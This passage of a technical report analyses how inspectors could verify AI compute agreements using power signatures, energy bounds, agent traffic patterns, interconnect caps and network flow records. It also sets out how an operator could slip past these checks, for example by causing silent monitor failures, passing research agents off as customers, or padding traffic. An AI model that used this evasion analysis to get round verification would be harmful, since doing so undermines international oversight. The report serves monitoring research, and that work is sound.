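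### Loud and silent failures

The check depends entirely on recordings that inspectors make while the operator controls the chip. The *fitting set* teaches the model what declared work looks like, and the *threshold set* determines how unusual a window must be before the program flags it. Kimpson removed declared work from one or both sets, or added recordings of training to them, and found that the check can fail in two ways. In a loud failure, it flags declared work, so the inspector can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms.

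| What the recordings contain | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work in the fitting set, decode and idling in the threshold set | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Only decode in both sets | Caught, but mostly because an alarm was already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Only decode in the fitting set, decode and idling in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
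| As in the first row, with training making up 5% of the threshold set | Best-hidden run missed | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
| As in the first row, with training making up 7% of the fitting set | Ordinary training of the whole model missed | Fewer flags than before | Silent |

The result in the third row could come from an honest mistake. The model's training data had no examples of idling, so it gave idle windows very high scores. The threshold set did include idling, which raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. An inspector would have seen no alarms, just as with a working monitor when there is no hidden training.

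The inspector therefore needs known test cases, which Kimpson calls positive controls. Now and then, someone runs a job that the inspector knows is training and checks that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the silent one in the third row flagged 0.17%, so one such test would have exposed the silent monitor. Ordinary training would not have exposed the fault in the fourth row, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of it while missing the best-hidden run entirely. The check needs no examples of forbidden work to learn from, but testing it requires examples that resemble declared work about as closely as the hidden work would.

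Inspectors also have to make sure that no training runs during the recordings, and to record on more than one day. In a rough comparison, a model fitted to four minutes of decode flagged 29% of the decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. With the full set of recordings, the check did much better, flagging 5 of 850 decode windows across five days.

### How far the result carries

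Kimpson tested one chip and one model with 168 million parameters. A frontier model is thousands of times larger and runs across many chips, and nobody has tried the check at that scale. In the simulation of a whole facility's power meter, Kimpson and colleagues also set their threshold on declared work. However, their tracker detects the rhythm of training and would miss other departures from the declaration.

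None of the five disguises adapted to the detector, and the thin margin suggests small changes might evade it. Kimpson also left out diluted low-rank adaptation, the disguise that was hardest for the trained classifiers to detect.

An operator serving real customers would have to declare much more than prefill, decode and idling on one model. It might serve a dozen models under loads that change by the minute, and process one customer's prefill in the same batch as another's decode. Kimpson recorded the two phases in separate runs and did not test how many more recordings a longer declaration would need. Any job the inspectors leave out of the recordings can cause false alarms, but adding jobs widens the range of signals that pass.

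### How much work a power meter could miss

Kimpson's check does not use the strength of the current, so it cannot measure how much work a chip has done. Total energy use might indicate this, because every operation uses energy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the power a site uses with what its declared jobs should need. If those jobs account for nearly all of the power, little should be left for undeclared work.

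The same job can use very different amounts of energy because the energy per operation depends on the data, the chip's voltage, and the format in which it stores numbers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much computation an operator could hide because of this uncertainty. Their bound, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, expressed as a share of what the chip could do at full speed over the same period in the declared number format.

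The inspector must accept any energy total that honest work could have produced, and so has to allow for declared work at its most expensive. A cheating operator runs that work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on hidden work. It gains a little more from the power that the chip uses for things other than computing, such as leakage and cooling, which the inspector also knows only within a range. The hidden work must fit into the chip's free time as well. The bound is the smaller of these two limits:

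β = min { [h × (r_max − r_min) + ΔP / F] / r_hidden , (1 − h) × γ }

The symbols have these meanings:

- *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up.
- *r_max* and *r_min* are the highest and lowest energy that one declared operation could cost.
- *ΔP* is the width of the range for power not used for computing.
- *F* is the chip's top speed in the declared number format.
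- *r_hidden* is the lowest energy that one hidden operation could cost.
- *γ* (gamma) is the top speed in the hidden work's number format divided by *F*.

The A100, an older Nvidia data center chip on which Kimpson and colleagues measured these values, can perform 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. If an operator declares work that takes up 42% of this capacity for one second, that is 131 trillion operations. At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, they could use between 144 and 287 joules, a range of 143 joules. A 41-watt range for the other power adds 41 joules over that second, for a total of 184. A hidden operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so 184 joules could power about 361 trillion of them. That is 1.16 times the chip's capacity of 312 trillion, the unit in which β is measured.

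The value is above one because the hidden work in this example uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2. In the 58% of the second left free, the chip can do about 362 trillion 8-bit operations, which is more than the number of 16-bit operations it could do in the whole second.

The figure of 1.16 is the worst case over all values of *h*, assuming the inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in the declared format. It also gives every quantity the value that most helps the cheater, and perhaps no single job can reach all of those values. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest and a cheating version of the same declared work. The cheating version processed data that needed less energy and used the savings for hidden work. Its total energy was low enough to pass the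 inspector's test, yet the hidden work came to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter that reads only total energy could miss a great deal of hidden work.

Further knowledge tightens the bound. If the inspector can rerun the declared work on trusted chips and measure its energy use, β falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic pieces of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured. The 0.51 picojoules in the example came from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Assuming that the chip is busy throughout narrows the range for the other power and lowers β to 0.059.

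These conditions are hard to meet. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran it, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no current method for establishing this. Without knowing the clock speed, β stays near 1. They also assumed, rather than measured, how closely energy use would match between the two sides' hardware. They give no formula for a whole site, but if a share of 0.059 applied to a hall of fifty thousand chips, nearly 3,000 chips' worth of work could go undetected, and many research experiments need only eight chips.

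The bound uses only total energy, so hidden work that stays within the energy allowance might still trigger the signature check through its power pattern. Using both methods should be stronger than using either alone, at least against computation the operator doesn't declare.

### When research agents match the declaration

No study has run a signature check on research agents, so the likely result has to be inferred from how the agents work. An agent's reasoning and coding consist of prefill and decode. If the operator has declared customer serving on the same model, the inspectors have already recorded both phases as permitted work. Scher and Thiergart's expectation about sports and cybersecurity should also apply to a customer's question and a research agent's. The check could then accept the agents as declared work.

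An agent running alone does have a distinctive power pattern. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a single coding agent on a server with two graphics chips. Together, the chips drew about 800 watts while the model was running and about 150 watts while the agent waited for a tool, such as a test program. When the server answered a steady stream of chat requests, the chips drew between 662 and 802 watts, depending on the load. The agent's bursts therefore used about as much power as busy chat serving, and its pauses left the chips nearly idle, but chat serving and idling are both on the declared list.

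The switches between the two might still stand out. In Kimpson's five days of decode recordings, the check flagged only windows that came first in their runs, perhaps because starting up looks different from steady work. An agent that starts and stops all day could produce many such windows, but so could a chip with few customers or a customer's own coding agent. Inspectors would have to record those patterns as permitted to avoid constant false alarms. If many agents shared one chip, some would be computing while others waited, which should fill in most of the pauses.

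The energy bound doesn't help here either. β measures computation missing from the declaration, and an operator that passes its agents off as customers declares all of their computation. The declared model did process the declared number of tokens, so the energy use matches the declaration. The operator has lied only about who requested the work and why. Even if the inspector could reduce β to zero, that wouldn't expose the agents, because their work is already included in the declared total.

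The experiments that agents launch are easier to catch. If a chip is declared for inference only, even a short training run should set off an alarm, and Kimpson's results suggest that this could happen within seconds, even for a single chip. An experiment that changes how a finished model answers, without training it, might look like ordinary serving. Kimpson used only one language model, so it is also unclear whether the check could tell one from another. This matters to an inspector enforcing a waiting period on a new model, because the operator could declare the old model and run its research agents on the new one.

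## Recognizing agents from memory use and timing

Even if a signature check classifies research agents as customer serving, the pattern of prefill and decode might still suggest to an inspector that an agent is running. A person chatting with a model usually sends a short question and reads a longer answer, while an agent rereads a long and growing context, writes a little, waits for a tool and starts again. But customers run agents too, so the inspector also needs to know whether research agents behave differently from customers' agents.

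### One agent session

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The server handles the session in a loop:

1. It reads the opening prompt, which contains the task, general instructions and a description of each tool, and stores the results in the KV cache.
2. The model writes a short output that ends with a tool call, such as a command to run the tests.
3. The tool runs, usually on another machine. The session now needs no computation from the chip, but its cache still takes up memory. The server can keep the cache, move it to cheaper memory or delete it.
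4. The tool's result arrives. If the cache has survived, the server only has to process the new text before the model writes its next step.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, often dozens of times, and the context grows each time. If it approaches the model's limit, the agent replaces it with a summary and the cache starts again from a short text.

The agent can also start subagents, copies that work on parts of the task in parallel. Each has its own cache, which fills quickly and is soon no longer needed.

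Three sets of recordings show the typical sizes. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* uses 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with at least 20 requests. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,265 sessions collected from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads* (Patel and Li, 2026) describes agents from about a hundred post-training runs at the company Applied Compute.

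| | SemiAnalysis | Zhu and colleagues | Patel and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input per model call | 142,016 tokens (median) | About 119,000 tokens from the cache and 875 new ones (medians) | Starts at around 10,000 tokens, and each tool result adds about 500 |
| Output per model call | 444 tokens (median) | 214 tokens (median) | Around 200 to 300 tokens |
| Wait for a tool | Varies; no typical figure | 0.3 seconds (median) | Around 1 second |
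| Parallel work | 44% of sessions have subagents | 1.2 tool calls per step on average | Counts parallel tool calls as one |

The waits vary far more than these typical values suggest. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. The share of an agent's working time spent on tools therefore depends on a few slow commands. It was about 60% in those sessions, 13% to 48% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), and 16%, 19% and 37% on the three kinds of task in *SPORK* (2026). Because the waits vary so much, an inspector can't look for a regular rhythm in agents the way the power-meter tracker does in training.

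Agents also differ in how much of their input comes from the cache. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten kinds of agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. Claude Code, which only adds to the end of its context, took up to 99% of its input from the cache. An agent that searches the web and writes reports rearranged its context at every turn, and its share fell to 1% or lower. A short agent task can also look much like a chat, because an agent's context typically starts at just 2,000 to 4,000 tokens (*SAGA*, 2026).

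### How much memory a session needs

The example model from the first section needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token. A chat with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, one of the usual test cases for chatbot serving, therefore needs

2,000 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 0.66 gigabytes.

An agent's request with the median input and output in the SemiAnalysis recordings needs

(142,016 + 444) × 327,680 bytes ≈ 46.7 gigabytes,

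or 71 times as much. Models with more compact caches need less for both. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 gigabytes for one Claude Code session with a large DeepSeek-V4 model. But the ratio between the two stays the same as long as the cache grows in step with the text.

An inspector who could see each session's cache could easily tell this agent from this chat. A reading for the whole chip is much less informative, because 47 gigabytes of cache could belong to one agent or to 71 people chatting. The usual counter for memory in use may not even show how much cache is in use, because serving programs such as vLLM reserve most of the chip's memory when they start, so the counter hardly changes as sessions come and go.

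### Many users on one chip

Batching also hides the pauses that Luo and colleagues measured in a single agent. In Zhu and colleagues' recordings, the model was generating for about 41% of the time it took to answer a request. If 100 such agents shared a group of chips and paused independently, about 41 would be generating at any moment, give or take 5 (about 12%). Chat requests could fill the remaining gaps.

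Some differences remain detectable after batching because they affect the average. For each new token, the chip has to read the session's cache as well as the weights, so long contexts increase memory traffic and slow output. Zhu and colleagues estimated that Codex's median output speed fell from about 74 tokens a second with 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 with 185,000. But speeds varied widely at every context length, probably in part because of scheduling and model version. A server could also be slow because it is serving many customers.

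The serving program's statistics are more promising. *AGFT* (2025) used seven of them, including the share of cache memory in use and how well the program was batching requests. It ran five typical inference workloads of 5,000 requests each on one A6000 chip, and each workload had a clearly different profile of average values. This suggests that it might be possible to tell a server full of agents from a server full of chats, even without data on individual sessions. However, the workloads ran one at a time, none of them consisted of agents, and nobody tried to disguise them. The statistics also come from software that the operator controls.

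Records of individual requests would help more, but they may not show which requests belong together. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that a session with several subagents looks the same as several unrelated conversations unless each request carries an identifier for its agent. SemiAnalysis worked with Anthropic to add such identifiers to Claude Code. An operator that writes its own agent software can leave them out, or change them so that one research project looks like many small customers.

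No published test appears to measure how often an inspector could distinguish agents from chat using any of these signals. Judging from the recordings, it should be feasible with honest records of individual sessions, and much harder with a power meter or chip counters on a shared server. Detecting agents would also be weaker evidence of automated AI research than it once might have been, since agents now account for a good part of ordinary customer serving.

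### Research agents and customers' coding agents

There also appears to be no published test of whether signals from chips or servers can distinguish research agents from customers' coding agents. Studies describe how each kind of agent behaves, but they used different models, tools and tasks, so comparisons between them are rough.

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed record of research agents. They gave four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, eight chips each and asked them to improve a small language model that had completed only its first stage of training. The agents chose the data, wrote training programs, ran experiments and decided what to try next. In 104 hours, they raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, about level with the developer's finished version at 66.5.

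The agents spent 87% of this time waiting for jobs to finish. They were reasoning for only 3.6% of it. A turn of work typically lasted 4 seconds, whereas a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. Other research agents had similar proportions:

- In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), about 90% of a ten-week project went to training or waiting in a queue for chips.
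- The system in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) makes no calls to its language model during training, which typically takes up more than 90% of the time.
- Experiments took 90% of the running time of the one research agent among the ten kinds that Chang and colleagues measured.

The share of time a session spends idle does not identify a research agent. The developers' sessions in the study by Zhu and colleagues were idle just as much as a research agent's, because waiting for a person took up 92% of the time they were open. Those waits were usually shorter, however. Half lasted less than 1.4 minutes, and only a tenth lasted longer than 20.6 minutes. A session that repeatedly goes idle for an hour or two, day and night, is therefore unusual for a programmer with a coding agent, but normal for a customer whose agent trains models. Chang and colleagues' research agent, for example, worked on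 machine learning competition problems that any data scientist could give to a commercial agent.

Long contexts don't separate the two groups either. The agents in the Athanor experiment made 8,243 model calls and read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache, about 546,000 per call. But a tenth of the Claude calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded read more than 467,000 tokens, and one in a hundred read more than 918,000.

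The research agents got more than 99% of their input from the cache, compared with 95.7% for the developers. However, the developers' cache misses mostly followed pauses in which a person was reading, thinking or typing. When a tool result started the next step, the cache supplied 97.5% of the developers' input. High reuse is therefore a better sign that no person is involved than that the work is research. Customers also run agents unattended, for instance to check code or to compile a report overnight.

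Zhu and colleagues collected the developer sessions in this comparison from their own daily research, in which they used coding agents to build, test and analyze computer systems. Their work is therefore close to the line between ordinary use and automated AI research. Customers who write web pages or accounting software may differ more from research agents, but an inspector would most easily mistake customers who do systems research for the operator's researchers.

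Research agents also start experiments on training clusters. An operator's agents would probably use the operator's own clusters, and a customer's agents would use chips that the customer rents. The serving chip works the same way wherever the tool runs, so the inspector would need network traffic or job records to tell where it ran.

If chip readings depend as little on content as Scher and Thiergart expect, even a perfect reading couldn't show whether a training program was for the operator's next model or a customer's. In the Athanor experiment, for example, Zhou and colleagues, who work at ByteDance and three universities, used another company's commercial model. Everything the campaign ran on that company's chips was therefore customer serving.

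The agents' model calls also use little of the computing that their research needs. In the Athanor experiment, the model calls cost $1,074 and the chips for experiments cost about $10,800. At the same rental price of $3.49 an hour, $1,074 would rent about three chips for the 104 hours, while the experiments had 32. *ComputeWise* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the tokens cost about $2 and the chip time for experiments about $520. An inspector who looks for research agents in the serving hall may therefore be looking for a small part of the project's computing.

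### Which model is running

An operator's research agents might use a model that isn't available to customers yet, which a waiting period would forbid. Memory use and timing could help detect this, because a larger model does more arithmetic and moves more data for each token.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 counters inside the chip and identifies families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy. The code published as sept-usc's *Wave* addresses the narrower question of whether a model is larger or smaller than a stated limit. The counters record the work in each matrix multiplication, which depends on the model's dimensions. The program searches for a model that would break the limit and still produce the same readings, and it reports a violation if it finds one. The tests set the limit 25% above or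 below the true size, and some disguised a model by splitting its layers into smaller multiplications.

The counters come from a tool for finding faults in chip programs, and reading them slows the work down. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. An inspector could therefore use the method for spot checks but not for continuous monitoring. The readings would also need protection against forgery, since the tool runs on the operator's computers.

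Even an accurate result would identify only the model's structure. If the operator trained an existing model further without changing its structure, the old and new versions would do the same arithmetic for each token. And if the research agents use a model that customers also have, as they did in the Athanor experiment, there is no difference in structure to detect.

### The limit on accuracy

A better classifier can't make up for signals that are too similar. Suppose the inspector has to decide whether a session belongs to a customer or a research agent, and both are equally likely. Let P(x) be the probability of getting reading x from a customer's coding agent, and Q(x) the probability of getting it from a research agent. The highest accuracy that any method can reach is

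best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

If the probabilities are identical, TV is 0 and the inspector can do no better than toss a coin. If the two kinds of agent never produce the same reading, TV is 1 and perfect accuracy is possible.

The following example uses invented numbers. The inspector knows only the longest pause in each session:

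| Longest pause | Customers' coding agents | Research agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 1 to 30 minutes | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| More than 30 minutes | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 0.3, so the best possible accuracy is 65%. The inspector can reach it by guessing "customer" after a short pause and "research agent" after a long one, and choosing at random for the rest. This correctly identifies 75% of customers and 55% of research agents.

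A flag is less likely to be correct when research agents are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions belong to research agents, and an inspector flags every session with a pause of more than 30 minutes. The rule catches 40 of the research sessions but also flags 990 customer sessions, so 96% of the flags are wrong. Changing the threshold can trade missed agents for false alarms, but no rule's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV.

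If the inspector knew that 25 independent sessions all came from the same source, the small differences would add up, and the accuracy in this example would rise above 95%. A better sensor could also help by finding a signal on which the two kinds of agent differ more. Neither more sessions nor a better sensor helps if the operator's agents and the customers' agents do the same things, because TV is then 0 however many sessions the inspector collects.

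### Bulk work that resembles agents

Operators also run large amounts of inference that doesn't come from research agents but may still be part of AI research. Reinforcement learning rollouts most closely resemble the inference of a research agent. Patel and Li's figures come from post-training, in which a model practices tasks using the same loop of short outputs and tool calls that it would later run for customers. An inspector who learned to recognize agents from such figures would also flag rollouts.

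Rollouts that run in fixed batches may differ from ordinary inference in their timing. The training program must wait for the slowest attempt before updating the weights, so the chips gradually run out of work. In the Athanor experiment, such waits left chips less than 10% busy for 155 chip-hours in total. A customer server doesn't normally empty out this way. But an operator has a good commercial reason to fill these gaps with other work, which would remove the sign even if the operator wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

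Generating synthetic training data with a model takes long runs of ordinary inference, and so does evaluating a model on thousands of test questions. In the Athanor experiment, generating samples took 17% of the available chip time, evaluations took 22%, and training took 54%. A detector that recognized only training would have missed about two fifths of the chip time that the agents' jobs used. Scher and Thiergart say that producing synthetic data could one day account for most of the cost of training.

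Nobody is waiting for each answer from a bulk job, so the operator can run such jobs in large, steady batches through the night, whereas demand from people chatting rises and falls. Patel and Li note that for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and other tasks without deadlines, the goal is to get as many tokens as possible for the money. Customers have such tasks too, such as processing a large archive of documents. A hall with full batches around the clock could be running customers' jobs, running safety tests or producing training data for the operator's next model.

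### The cost of hiding

The cost of disguising research agents depends on what the operator wants them to look like, and making them look like people chatting would be expensive. To hide the reuse of long contexts, the operator could process the whole text again at every step instead of reading it from the cache. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, cache reads made up 59.5% of the cost, at a tenth of the price of fresh input. Without the cache, the same sessions would cost more than six times as much at list prices.

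The operator could instead fill the waits with useless requests, so that its agents never appear idle. The agents in the Athanor experiment were working about 9% of the time. Filling the rest at the same rate would multiply the cost of their model calls by about 11 and nearly double the cost of the whole project. Real requests from other users, however, would fill the same gaps on the chip and earn money.

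Changing the timing is much less disruptive. If the operator delayed each of the 8,243 model calls by 10 seconds to fit it into a convenient batch, the four agents would lose about 23 hours between them, or 5.5% of their combined time. Some of that delay would overlap with experiments that were running anyway. A 10-second delay matters little when an agent already waits hours for its results, though a person waiting for a chatbot would notice it.

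An operator that only wants its research agents to resemble customers' coding agents may not have to change anything. It can run both on the same servers with the same agent software, and use the research agents to fill capacity that customers leave free at night. In the example with invented numbers, if research agents made up 5% of the sessions on such a server, the share of sessions with a pause of more than 30 minutes would rise from 10% to 11.5%. To notice this, an inspector would need to know the customers' normal share to within about a percentage point, and that share could change whenever customers started using a new agent.

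## Reading traffic between servers and at the site boundary

An inspector can measure network traffic between servers and at the site boundary. The volume of traffic between servers can show whether many chips are training one model together. At the site boundary, where requests come from and where answers go may help to show who is using the model. Chip readings cannot show this, because a chip does the same work for a customer's agent as for the operator's.

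### Gradients and tokens

When several groups of chips train one model, each group processes its own examples and calculates a gradient, a list with one correction for every weight. The groups have to combine their gradients before they update the model. In inference, each group holds a complete copy of the model and answers its own requests without data from the other groups, and only text goes in and out.

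Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At 2 bytes per number, one gradient takes up

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes.

Each group sends and receives this amount at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, or 10¹¹ as a rough order of magnitude. For inference, they assumed a unit of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens a second at 2 bytes per token:

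72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second,

or roughly 10⁶. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between groups as inference does. An interconnect limit uses this gap by capping the traffic at a level that serving rarely reaches and large training runs cannot live with.

Scher and Thiergart had already calculated such a cap for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 chips. Each group needed 131 gigabytes a second for training and 85 kilobytes a second for inference. They then assumed that a cheater could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, which would reduce the training traffic to 13 megabytes a second. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second to slow even this cheater down by a factor of about 100.

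A cheater could also split one model by layers, so that each group computes a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that such a chain would process only 12.5 tokens a second with 125 kilobytes a second of bandwidth. Even with a hundredfold improvement, it would be about 2,000 times slower than the original Llama training run.

### A prototype with two servers

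Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each, connected by a 100-gigabit link. A program on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. They trained two language models across the servers and ran inference with one model each for text, images and video.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second, with almost nothing in between |
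| Generating images, one every two seconds | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 megabyte a second, with long gaps |
| Answering in text | About 0.01 megabytes a second on average |
| Loading a model | A brief spike above 1 megabyte a second |

The limit was 1 megabyte a second, which the inspector could use either as an alarm trigger or as a hard cap. A separate alarm went off if more than 2 gigabytes crossed the link in an hour. All three kinds of inference stayed below 1 megabyte a second once the model was loaded. The margin was small for images, though, and an image service running at 0.7 megabytes a second without a break would pass 2 gigabytes within the hour.

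The low-communication run used a method called DiLoCo, in which each of the two servers trains its own copy of the model for 500 steps before the copies are averaged. This reduced total traffic about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The run still triggered the alarm because its bursts of traffic were far above the limit.

A hard cap on bandwidth would have slowed this run much less than an ordinary training run. At 1 megabyte a second, transferring 10 terabytes takes about 116 days, but 100 gigabytes takes 28 hours. The model had 8 billion weights, and a larger one would need proportionally longer for each exchange. Training methods are also still improving. The tests in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, published in 2026, used links of 100 and 200 megabits a second, at least 12 times the prototype's limit. They showed a tradeoff between the quality of the model and keeping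 the chips busy.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's own machines. It also watched only the main network connection and the link between the chips and their host computer, and could miss short bursts between samples. Scher and Thiergart instead propose network equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting, which inspectors would check with cameras and surprise visits. They would also consider a metal enclosure around each group to block hidden radio links.

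The fast setting is necessary because loading the Llama model at 125 kilobytes a second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting briefly, for instance once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention another option, sending the weights first to a server that the inspector trusts and letting them into the hall only after a check that they are permitted. That check could also help enforce a waiting period, since a new model would have to pass the check before any research agent in the hall could use it.

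### Drawing the line around a group of chips

The cap has to surround all the machines that serve one request. Chips that share a model exchange data constantly, even during inference, and the prototype was too small to show how much this matters in a large service. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes running prefill and decode on separate machines as standard for large services, which means the KV cache has to move between them. In tests with six models, a server with eight H200 chips produced between 0.8 and 60 gigabits of cache a second. The top rate, equal to 7.5 gigabytes a second, is higher than the traffic from the prototype's training runs.

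Placing the cap between the prefill and decode machines would stop ordinary customer serving. Moonshot proposes putting some of the prefill in a different data center, which for one model would need a line of about 170 gigabits a second for 512 chips. Such a line could easily carry low-communication training as well, so the inspector could no longer treat heavy traffic on it as a sign of a violation.

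The cap also needs to rise as chips get faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy unit of 72 chips needs 1.4 megabytes a second for text, which is already above their limit unless the operator compresses the tokens further.

### What fits inside the limit

An interconnect limit hinders training experiments that need more than one group of chips. Many research experiments need only eight chips, and a group of 128 can run 16 of them at once. The limit would slow research mainly when a promising idea needs a larger test.

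Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the limit against reinforcement learning or low-rank adaptation. They warn that it may not work against either, because both need less traffic between groups than ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart add that a cap would not stop inference that produces synthetic training data.

The research agents' own reasoning and coding would continue at full speed, because the cap lets text through. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the method is meant to separate training from inference and can't tell inference on one model from inference on another.

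### Connections across the site boundary

At the edge of the site, an inspector can examine where requests come from. Network equipment can produce a flow record for each connection, listing the addresses at both ends, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction, but none of the content. The network taps proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would also record the content for later checking.

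In principle, different users leave different records at the boundary:

| User | Traffic across the boundary |
|---|---|
| Person chatting | Short requests in, longer answers out |
| Customer's agent | Many long requests in, short answers out, with the tools on the customer's side |
| Operator's agent with its tools on site | None, except when it fetches papers, code or data |
| Operator's agent with experiments at another site | Programs out and results in, to and from a few fixed addresses |
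| Operator's employee working from home | Much the same as a customer |

An inspector may thus notice an operator's agent because the chips work without any matching request from outside. To see the agent's other connections, the inspector would also have to measure traffic inside the site. The model server usually exchanges messages only with the agent software, which then contacts the code sandbox, the repository and the experiment cluster, so flow records from the serving hall alone would miss those contacts.

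An address alone also proves little. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their employees' computers, points out that many AI services sit behind delivery networks that they share with unrelated services. An inspector at a data center has a similar problem with incoming requests, which may arrive from the delivery network's address rather than the customer's.

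Encrypted traffic gives some clue to the software at the other end. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026), network sensors could see only the opening handshake, addresses, ports and flow statistics of agents' encrypted tool calls, but this was enough to tell that the calls came from a program rather than a web browser. This would help separate agents from people, but not the operator's agents from its customers' agents, since both are programs.

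An operator that owns the site could alter its flow records, so the inspector would need separate equipment on every line entering the building, and some assurance that there are no other lines.

### Comparing tokens with bytes

Flow records can also support a rough calculation. If the hall generates *T* tokens a second, *B* bytes a second leave for customers, and each token needs at least *b* bytes, then the number of tokens that stay inside is at least

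T − B / b.

Suppose the hall generates 10 million tokens a second, and 12 megabytes of text leave the site each second. If each token takes up at least 2 bytes, that text contains at most 6 million tokens, so at least 4 million tokens a second stay inside.

This shortfall could come from research agents, but also from safety screening or from reasoning the service doesn't show its users. Its size also depends heavily on *b*. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could bring text below one bit per token, in which case all 10 million tokens would fit into 1.25 megabytes a second and the calculation would prove nothing.

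In practice, services often send much more than the minimum. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) estimates that English text takes up about 4.5 characters per token, and sending tokens one at a time adds extra data to each one. Images distort the comparison further, since a one-megabyte image takes up as much space as about 220,000 tokens of plain text. The inspector could measure the typical number of bytes per token in real customer sessions, but the operator could fill any gap with meaningless data. Replacing the missing 4 million tokens at 4.5 bytes each would take 18 megabytes a second, about 0.14% of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link.

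Incoming traffic may be a better guide to agent activity. If the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, a typical agent call in the SemiAnalysis recordings would bring about 640 kilobytes into the site and send 2 kilobytes out. An operator's agent on site could make the same call without any of this traffic crossing the boundary. Apparently no one has published a test of either comparison at a real data center, and both require a trustworthy token count.

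### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a message but not its size or timing. Chat services usually send an answer while the model is still generating it, so an observer sees a series of small packets whose sizes and spacing depend on the text. Researchers have mostly studied this as a threat to users' privacy. An inspector would rely on the same signals as an eavesdropper, and the operator could hide them with the defenses that normally protect users.

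McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on a single topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure of how well it found the target conversations without raising false alarms. Extrapolating from this much smaller test, they projected that even with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the targets on those 17 models with no false alarms.

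The researchers also tried three defenses: adding random filler to each packet, sending tokens in batches, and inserting fake packets. On versions of GPT-4o mini, which was hard to protect, each lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points. Batches of five or more tokens worked much better for most other models. The fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. These defenses have to keep the answer looking live to a person watching the screen. A research agent doesn't need this, so the operator could send it each answer in one piece.

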